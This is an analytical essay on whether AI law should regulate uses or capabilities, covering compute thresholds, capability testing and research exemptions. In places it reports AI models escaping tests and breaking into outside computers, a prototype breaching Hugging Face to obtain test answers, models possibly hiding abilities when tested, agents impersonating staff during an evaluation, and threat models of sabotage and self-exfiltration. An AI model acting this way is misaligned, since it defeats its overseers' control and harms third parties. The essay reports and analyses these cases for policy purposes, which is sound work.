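- Nobody can make a general tool safe for every use.
- Rules on models burden harmless users.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) give the most careful academic defence of regulating uses in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They note that the same model can write a children's story, draft a contract and fix a program. The story might be unsuitable for children, the contract might expose a client's secrets, and the program might have a security hole. These problems have little in common, so a rule for the whole model can refer only to something all its uses share, such as training compute. Wang and colleagues call the result "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

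Testing is also easier when the use is fixed. The developer of a credit-scoring program can set aside some past loans, have the program predict which borrowers defaulted, and count its mistakes. A general-purpose model has no single task to count mistakes on, and its behaviour can change when a company gives it new instructions or trains it further. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can test how a model will use a tool that doesn't exist yet. But some faults occur across many uses. A model that invents sources may mislead both lawyers and doctors, and its developer can work on the problem once for everyone.

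Medicine is the clearest example of the premise about regulators. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. A medical regulator would have to learn about AI, but that is a smaller task than learning about medicine, banking, policing and every other field where AI is used, as a general AI regulator would have to do.

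Some dangerous uses don't belong to any regulated sector, though. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US government relies too much on laws written for other industries and needs a new expert agency. In Case C, where a company uses its unreleased model to build the next one, there is no equivalent of a medical regulator. A use-based law could list automated AI research as a high-risk use, but that would mean regulating research, which many supporters of use-based rules want to avoid.

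The case for regulating the uses of general tools, rather than the tools themselves, is partly about fairness. Jeremy Howard argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that if a law made developers liable for every misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make general tools. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, makes a similar point in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, arguing that attacking someone is a crime whether or not the attacker uses a hammer, and that there is no separate law on how to make hammers.

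Punishing misuse works for a hammer because one attacker can hurt only a few people before the police arrive. Liability comes after the harm. It can deter people who fear prosecution and get a fraud victim's money back, but nobody could pay for an engineered pandemic. Suing the developer wouldn't necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues explain that courts usually limit liability to harm a company could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. And if another company has retrained the model, a court may struggle to work out whose changes caused the damage.

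A rule on a model applies to everyone who uses it, including people who only want help with their emails. It may also give developers a reason to achieve the same result with a different technique. Wang and colleagues compare this to European rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules target one method of changing DNA, so seed companies turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, although the resulting plants may be no safer.

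Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be at least as onerous as rules on models, because every business that adopts AI has to comply. A thousand small employers might each have to assess the same hiring software. Some would decide not to buy it, which would hurt the developer as well.

### Ng's electric motors

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, compared AI models to electric motors in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in late 2023. A motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car is an application of it. Regulating motors in general is hard, but a regulator can list what might go wrong with a car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, yet either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng concludes that governments should regulate medical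 devices, biological products and weapons, and that regulating AI models by size makes as little sense as regulating motors.

This is a good argument against using size as a measure of danger, since a small model can give fatal medical advice and a huge one may be used only to summarise meetings. But it doesn't rule out that some capabilities are dangerous in themselves. A motor in a bioweapons laboratory contributes none of the knowledge that goes into the weapon and is easy to replace, whereas a model that could design a new pathogen would supply knowledge that most attackers lack.

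Governments regulate some motor equipment by what it can do. International nuclear export controls cover certain electronic drives that can run motors at 600 hertz or more, because they can spin the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A factory that wants one for a harmless purpose may still need a licence. Blender motors are unaffected, because the controls use a much more specific measure than horsepower.

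Ng expected AI that finds security flaws to help defenders more than attackers, except when an attacker has much better tools than its victim, as a hostile state might when attacking a regional bank. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public to prevent that kind of imbalance. Anthropic had to base that decision on what the model could do, because it couldn't know what millions of future users would want to do with it.

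Ng argued that good advice doesn't make the laboratory work behind a bioweapon easy, just as a chatbot's advice doesn't win anyone an Olympic medal. As a warning sign, Ng suggested that drug companies would probably be producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could make such a weapon with AI. Anthropic reports a tenfold speed-up in parts of drug design, which is a step in that direction but still a long way from it.

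The statement also includes a rough estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within 100 years. Ng assumes a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to do so. Multiplying these gives one in 10 million. Ng presents the numbers as a hypothetical example, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each were ten times higher, the result would be one in 10,000, which a government would probably take seriously.

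Ng would regulate applications by their reach as well as their use, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project testing on 100. That makes sense for disinformation, which does more damage when more people see it, but less sense for a weapon, which needs only one user, or for Case C, where the users are a company's own staff. Ng's statement describes a model that is still in a company's data centre, with no end users, as "essentially a piece of math", but a model that engineers rely on every day already has end users.

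### LeCun's products and research

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that governments could regulate products that might endanger the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but should leave research and development alone. He argued that restricting research only reduces the knowledge people could use to make the technology safer. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that LeCun also warned of "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

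In the letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng praises the EU's draft AI Act for regulating uses of software such as sorting job applications and predicting crime, but objects to the reporting duties it would put on developers of general-purpose models.

LeCun didn't count all AI development as research. He considered OpenAI's work on GPT-4 to be product development, since the company was building something to sell and no longer explained how its technology worked. The company in Case C is also building something to sell, so it couldn't easily claim LeCun's protection for research. But LeCun mainly wanted to regulate products that reach the public, and the product in Case C hasn't, so his distinction between products and research doesn't resolve this case, the most difficult one.

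LeCun also thought it was too early for safety rules on human-level AI, which he compared to designing seat belts before there are cars. That argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, when AI writes most of the code at some leading companies. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) objects that the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, although at least one of the models was already on sale.

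Ng accepted one exception to the rule against regulating research. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on containment measures for some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). Ng thought they were right because an engineered virus could escape and infect people, but saw no realistic risk of AI escaping. Ng meant an AI that outsmarts all of humanity, which hasn't happened. But models have since escaped from a test and got into strangers' computers, so Ng's reasoning now supports at least some containment rules for AI experiments.

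### Is safety a property of a model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Ng. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people usually can't say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will be used.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening something harmful. The email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and the details are attached. Only the attachment is harmful, and the model isn't given it, so a model can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. Homework raises the same problem, because a student's question looks like anyone else's.

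Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same approach for biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. To rule out helping an attacker, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked. Such a refusal also blocks a lot of legitimate work, but Anthropic's decision shows that a company can think it worthwhile.

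Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images of people who hadn't consented as another exception, but changed their minds because a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images. They think this is a reasonable trade-off, but that blocking all emails would not be.

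This correction weakens their headline claim. If blocking nudes makes a model safer with acceptable drawbacks, then safety depends partly on what the model will do, and the dispute is about which refusals justify their drawbacks. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, takes roughly this position. It accepts that some safety measures belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use the model, but rejects any blanket rule against putting them in the model itself.

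This argument has a bigger problem as a case for use-based rules. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in software but can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that training it to refuse attackers won't work well. But a law about use has the same difficulty, because attackers won't reveal their purpose to the regulator either. The remaining options are to strengthen the software, watch for suspicious users, or limit who gets the model, and limiting access is a restriction on the model.

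Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the first two. They note that an account is easier to judge after hundreds of requests than after one, and they want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Monitoring is a practical answer to criminals who hide their purpose, though it puts the duty on the company running the model. It doesn't work against a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

They still list the 2024 essay among their foundational ones in *At a glance*, but their emphasis has changed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues mainly that restrictions on powerful models won't last. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. Enforcing a ban would therefore take ever more control over what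 companies and researchers could publish.

Their alternative is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They would pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that organisations usually adopt new technology slowly while an attacker doesn't have to wait, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

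Their latest statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), announces a new research organisation. It calls for a "broad portfolio of defenses", with resilience at the centre and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) as only one part. They now say they take frontier AI seriously as a transformative technology and expect very capable models to remain widely available.

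This argument strongly supports spending more on defence, but it doesn't really support use-based rules. A company that checks DNA orders is controlling materials, and a hospital that fixes its software is protecting itself. Both measures would help whether or not the law also regulated models. If restrictions gain only a few months, a government benefits most by using that time to prepare.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

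In 2024 California came close to enacting SB 1047, a much stricter law than SB 53. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to plan how to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have needed a way to switch off models they directly controlled. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

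Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his reasons in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) resembled Ng's argument. Newsom objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

But Newsom also complained that the bill covered too little. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". His objection is to measuring danger by size and cost, so a better test of capability would address it as well as a use-based rule would. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from about the same time that probably fell below the bill's threshold but could beat many frontier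 models at coding.

Other parts of the message fit badly with use-based rules. Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which rules out relying on liability alone. He also asked for a solution informed by analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He mentioned signing more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous month, but presented them as one part of the answer.

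Newsom's actions after the veto also suggest that he hadn't rejected rules on models. He worked with Fei-Fei Li and other experts on a new approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) listed several possible triggers for regulation, including a model's test results and its use in areas such as housing and criminal justice. It suggested that test results may suit laws meant to discourage misuse of dual-use capabilities, which have both helpful and harmful applications. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill but lighter duties. By November 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

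### Where the case is strongest

Use-based rules work best for decisions such as hiring and lending. A bank that rejects a loan application is easy to identify, keeps records and already has a regulator. The regulator can check whether similar applicants got different answers without knowing how much compute went into the model. A biased spreadsheet can do the same harm as a biased frontier model, so a law that covered only the frontier model would leave applicants exposed to the same harm from simpler tools.

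Medical devices are also a strong case for regulating uses, because the manufacturer has to say what the device is for, which gives everyone something specific to test. A cancer detector, for example, can be tested on whether it reliably finds tumours in the patients it is meant for.

General-purpose models make even these rules harder to enforce, because people can use the models without buying special software. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot is using AI for hiring, but the rejected applicants may never find out. The employer is still responsible for the decision, and a regulator can investigate if the pattern of rejections looks unfair.

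| Use of AI | Who is responsible? | Can a regulator check? | Can a court repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The employer | Yes, from records of who got the job | Usually |
| Credit | The lender | Yes, from loan decisions | Usually |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer and the hospital | Yes, in tests before sale | Partly, since some injuries are permanent |
| Phishing | A criminal, often abroad | Rarely, unless the model's host is watching | Sometimes, if the police recover the money |
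| Making a biological weapon | The attacker | Only if someone notices the preparations | No |
| Building the next model (Case C) | The developer | Only if it knows about the work | It depends on what goes wrong |

Wang and colleagues generally prefer regulating uses, but they would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions: rules on uses are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Biased hiring fails the first condition because employment regulators can already deal with the employer. Help with biological weapons probably meets the first two, but the third depends on how many legitimate biologists the rule would also stop.

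## What is the case for regulating capability, and can a law measure it?

The case for regulating capability is that a powerful enough model can do serious harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use, or through a use lawmakers didn't think to list. A law can measure capability, but only roughly. Training compute is easy to count, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Direct tests measure ability itself, but they are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

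### The 2023 white paper

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the approach in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jeremy Howard responded to this white paper in his 2023 essay, although he is also among the people its authors thank for comments.

Most laws and proposals at the time looked at where people used AI, such as policing or infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were useful but would miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons:

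- A model can gain a dangerous ability without its developer noticing. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly, although researchers dispute this.
- Developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, because users keep finding ways round the safeguards.
- Models spread quickly, because running one costs far less than training it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them online for anyone to download.

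"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement, possibly including separate licences to develop and to release frontier models. It said licences might be excessive for the models of 2023. It also warned that rules on development could burden safety research and strengthen established companies, which was much of Howard's complaint.

The paper's definition covers models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because duties such as testing have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has those abilities. A footnote suggests starting with models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, which was probably more than any developer had used as of 2023. California and New York later chose the same threshold, and at least two developers have since passed it.

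### Harm before release

Carmakers crash-test their cars and toymakers check for choking hazards before they sell anything, because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contends that powerful AI is different, because a company can endanger the public just by having a model or using it in-house. It gives three main ways this could happen:

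- **Theft.** Criminals or a foreign government could steal the weights. A company can close a public service or tell its staff to stop using a model, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.
- **Misuse by staff.** Employees could use the model for their own ends while few people outside the company knew that it existed.
- **Loss of control.** A model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging the company's research or copying its own weights to outside computers. This could happen even during training.

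A safety test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR still supports such tests, because they can stop outside users from doing a lot of harm.

In January 2025 this was mostly a prediction. The Hugging Face breach, carried out mostly by an unreleased prototype, was later a real case of lost control. But the breach was a search for the answers to a test, which is very different from sabotaging the developer.

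The evidence on theft is weaker. David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites the LLaMA leak in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. But Meta had already announced LLaMA and was sharing the weights with outsiders. The leak shows how fast weights spread once they are out, but it is little evidence of how easily a thief could take them from a secret project.

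Janków's better point is that safety research can produce dangerous models, much as virologists sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. A developer may also discover during testing that its new model is too dangerous to release. Even if the developer withholds the model, someone could steal it.

Janků concludes that governments should define which systems are too risky to build and require guarantees of safety before development starts. It is hard to see how a developer could guarantee anything about a model it hasn't trained. METR's recommendations are much more modest, and a company could follow them now. METR asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before most staff start using a model, secure their model weights before building something more powerful, monitor internal use, and publish their policies on all three.

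The same reasoning counts against the popular precaution of delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from AI Futures Notes, warns against this. If a government delays a release by three months while staff keep using the model, it protects the public from the company's customers for that time, but not from thieves, staff or the model itself. The delay also widens the access gap.

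Outsiders have started to examine this period before release. Wiblin (2026) describes a METR project in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to run a rogue AI there undetected. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily. Under a use-based law, a regulator would have little reason to ask for such a test, because there was no product or customer.

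### Too many uses to regulate one by one

In late 2023 Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee about the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill to regulate AI across the economy. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Harris called regulating a model like ChatGPT through its uses a "losing game of whac-a-mole". Harris said nobody could count all the uses of such a tool, which might be applied to health care today, space exploration tomorrow and software engineering the day after.

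This isn't a strong objection if taken literally, because a law has to list only the dangerous uses. The EU's list of high-risk uses, for example, leaves out most of what people do with chatbots. The objection is stronger when nobody has thought of the danger yet, or when there is no user to regulate because the model is acting against its own developer.

Harris similarly limited the argument to the more extreme risks. For the rest, Harris wanted rules on applications, and called the two approaches "deeply complementary". Another witness, Adrian Schauer, who runs a home-care software company, gave an example of a less extreme risk that a capability threshold would not help with. Schauer worried that the law would make toolmakers responsible for decisions that belong to their users, such as how a health system shares out care between patients.

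openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology* records Harris's recommendations. One was that the bill should explicitly cover research and development, because powerful models attract thieves from the moment development begins, and accidents become more likely as the models gain abilities. Another was to forbid anyone from developing a model above a certain amount of compute until they could prove that it wouldn't have certain dangerous capabilities.

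The second recommendation conflicts with Harris's claim, in the same statement to the committee, that there was no known way to predict which capabilities would emerge as developers used more compute. If that is right, no developer could supply the proof, so the rule would be a ban.

Harris also reported that researchers at leading AI companies thought AI might pose risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction by 2026. Given Anthropic's judgement this September about Mythos 5.1 and known chemical and biological weapons, that warning was more accurate than many people would have guessed. The Canadian bill could not have addressed these risks because it failed in January 2025, according to a later witness's committee testimony on openparliament.ca.

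### Purpose is easy to declare and easy to change

Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find instead of useful medicines. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A regulator who had checked the system's purpose before the experiment would have found medical research.

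A use-based rule depends on someone stating the purpose truthfully and sticking to it. Under the EU AI Act, the provider itself specifies the intended purpose. In Case B, the developer can't easily tell the biologist from someone planning to make a toxin. In Case C, where a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, staff could move the model from experiments to ordinary engineering in an afternoon without changing its weights.

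Capability is harder to misdescribe than purpose, because a regulator can in principle test the model. New tools and further training can add to a model's capability, but a change in its owner's plans doesn't make it less able to design a toxin.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example exposes the weakness of this argument. A regulator who knows a model's capability knows how much harm it could do, but very little about whether it will. Anderljung and colleagues accept this.

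The drug-discovery system is also an awkward example for capability-based rules as most people write them, because it was a narrow tool that a law about frontier models would not have covered. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude narrow models, arguing that somebody who builds a dangerous one generally knows what they are doing, so courts can more easily hold them responsible. That reasoning works for a model trained to make viruses more virulent, but less well for a system whose builders were trying to cure people.

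### What follows for research exemptions

These arguments support imposing some duties on research with dangerous models, but not all the duties that a product has to meet. If the worry is that someone will steal the model or that it will get out, the relevant duties are security and containment. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

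Theft is one of their reasons for starting this early. They add that companies use models internally and try them on paid testers before launch, and that some developers may never release a model and instead use it to make something else to sell. That last possibility, which they raised three years before most of the current dispute, is close to Case C.

Their comparison with aircraft is helpful. An American engineer who builds an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly it and must accept restrictions, which generally include avoiding densely populated areas. The authorities don't require the prototype to meet airliner standards first, because the engineer uses the test flights to find out whether it can.

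Applied to AI, the distinction looks something like this:

| Duty | For a released product | For research with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes, unless the developer publishes them | Yes, from the start of training |
| Limit what the model can reach | Yes | Yes, especially during hacking tests |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Before release | Before most staff use it |
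| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse dangerous requests | Yes | No, because researchers may need the model to comply |
| Give customers instructions | Yes | No, because there are no customers |

The doctoral student in Case A would have none of these duties, because the model is too weak to be worth stealing. The company in Case C would have the research duties no matter what it called the work. In Case D, where a company tests an unreleased model's hacking ability, the testers could still switch off the model's refusals, but they would first have to check that the test machines weren't connected to the internet.

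Security duties are also pointless for weights that are already public. When a university group downloads an open model to study deception, guarding its copy achieves nothing, because anyone can download the same weights. But if the group then trains the model to be more deceptive or better at hacking, its own version might need protecting.

Regulating capability is difficult in practice because researchers often don't know whether a model is dangerous until they have studied it, and by then security should already be in place. A law therefore needs a warning sign that is available before anyone has tested the model. The main attraction of training compute is that it provides one.

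### Counting computation

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as European Parliament Research puts it, but it uses training compute to identify the most capable ones. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

A developer can estimate its total before training begins. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simple formula:

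training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and training tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve that prediction.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

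This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but a little over a third of California's. Because the two legislatures chose different numbers, the EU would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, while California wouldn't count it as a frontier model.

A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia H100 chips run at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about six weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

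The simple formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If our example used a tenth of them, the total would be about 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds, though the model file would be just as large.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith might really have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the line. It also has rules on what to include:

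- If another model writes private training data, the computation for writing it counts, including any data the company throws away. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.
- Evaluations and red-teaming don't count, which is sensible, because otherwise a company near the line would have a reason to do fewer safety tests.
- Failed experiments with generated data don't count, nor does exploratory research that only teaches people how to train more efficiently.

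Under the Act, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to match the most advanced models. The company can try to show that it doesn't, and if the European Commission agrees, the extra duties stop. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. So the EU uses compute to decide which models to look at first, and can correct the result in either direction.

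### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Training compute was a reasonable measure of capability when developers improved models mainly by using more of it. It still matters a great deal, but developers now have several other ways to improve a model, and the thresholds miss most of them.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while needing about 3% of the compute. If a company could match that ratio with our 400-billion-parameter model, the copy would take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold. The Commission's rules don't count the teacher's training toward the copy's total. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the 3% figure may not hold for larger models,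 but even a much higher percentage would keep the copy below the threshold.

Capability also depends on computation at the time of use. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan report suggestions that, with enough thinking time, such a model can perform like a far larger one. If two customers download the same model, the one with the bigger data centre has the more capable system. A threshold based on training computation does not count this difference.

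Capability is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

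This is the price of using a model, however, and the thresholds count the computation needed to train one. For training, the author of Epoch AI's piece on software progress guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Here is what that would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

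| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Under the middle estimate, a model that just reaches California's training compute threshold today would be matched by a model below the EU's threshold soon after the end of next year. Under the fastest estimate, the compute needed to match it would fall within two years to below 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission starts treating a model as general-purpose. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an even higher estimate of progress under one way of weighting the data.

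I wouldn't base a law on any single row of that table. Epoch's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and some of the gains may be available only to developers with a lot of compute. In one comparison, switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at a small scale and 26 when the researchers used 30 times as much compute. A small laboratory might therefore catch up more slowly than the average suggests.

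Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or 10-fold about every 17 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while it misses models below it that have old frontier capabilities.

The Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technology changes, but moving it can't both spare ordinary models unnecessary duties and catch more of the dangerous ones. Raising it would exempt more models of both kinds, and lowering it would cover more of both.

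Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it is getting harder to say what counts as training. If a run fails halfway and the company restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does everything it does for customers count as training? States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them just below the threshold.

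One of their questions is about Case C. Suppose the company's internal model discovers a much more efficient way to train, and the successor takes too little compute to reach the threshold. The successor might be more dangerous, but only the older model would be covered.

The Commission's guidelines partly answer this, but the rules are ageing quickly. They exclude research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". In Case C a model learns the lessons, so the company might have to count those experiments after all. Probably no one had that case in mind when drafting the sentence.

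Compute still has advantages as a measure. A developer knows the approximate total in advance, a regulator can compare it with the company's chips and electricity bills, and training a frontier model is always deliberate. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute thresholds, conceded that nobody had found another property of models that worked better. Compute remains a decent way to pick out the models that most need testing, as long as the law doesn't treat every model below the threshold as safe.

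### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation, such as the hacking test in Case D, tries to measure directly what a model can do. Testers build tasks that require a specific ability, let the model try each one many times, and compare the results with a level set in advance or with what human experts can do.

Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons is harder, because testers can't let a volunteer make one. They use substitutes, such as expert questions or harmless laboratory work, and check whether people with the model do better than people without it. The result depends partly on how well the substitute resembles the real task.

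Evaluations can't trigger duties that have to begin before training, because there is no model to test yet. They are more useful for deciding what should happen after training, such as whether staff may use the model widely. A law that relies on evaluations also needs somebody to carry out tests like the one in Case D, so it has to leave room for that kind of research.

**The result of a capability test depends on the testers' tools and effort.** A model that breaks into a test network can hack, but a failure may mean either that the model can't or that the testers gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Anderljung and colleagues list several techniques that improved models after release, including giving them a calculator or search engine and adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Janků notes that researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200, so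 testing the public version with that training intact may reveal little about what a thief could do with the weights.

Overlooking a model's ability during testing matters more in law than in science, because a company that misses one may escape expensive duties. A law that depends on test results therefore has to specify how hard the testers must try, including which tools they give the model and whether they retrain it first.

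**No single number captures a model's capability.** Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering. In November, Epoch tried six models, including the top two on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, according to its *Publications* page.

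A model can be the best in the world on average and still be disappointing to work with, or it can be mediocre at office work and very good at finding security flaws. A safety law should therefore test for the particular ability that worries lawmakers. The American executive order of June 2026 does this by testing only for hacking ability.

**Models may behave differently when tested.** Janků warns that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The break-ins of 2026 offer some indirect evidence that models' beliefs about being tested affect their behaviour. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, though another carried on regardless. Stopping an attack isn't the same as hiding an ability, but a test is less reliable if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

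**Tests can do harm.** Epoch AI reports three incidents in October 2026 in which AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in another organisation's evaluation, involving Trajectory Labs. They didn't reach any private data. Requiring more evaluations without better containment would probably produce more incidents like these.

### Who checks the tests?

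The tests under the June 2026 order are classified, with good reason. A developer could train its model to do well or badly on a published test, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests are too easy, whether officials apply them consistently, or whether a favoured company got an easier version. A developer that disagrees with its result can't ask an independent expert to repeat the test. Letting outside evaluators with security clearance examine the tests would help with some of these problems, though the public would still have to trust the evaluators.

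Published evaluations have limits too. After testing GPT-4.5, METR (2025) concluded that neither its own evaluations nor the results OpenAI had shared were enough to rule out all large-scale risks. METR thought the model was unlikely to pose such risks, but mainly because of what it knew about AI models in general. That is a reasonable basis for an expert's opinion, but a regulator would find it harder to defend in court as grounds for imposing duties on one model and not another.

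The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and says it will take this into account when enforcing the Act. The AI Office may develop a common approach. Until it does, two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission now also has the power to evaluate models itself before release, although the Act may not cover a model that the company never intends to release.

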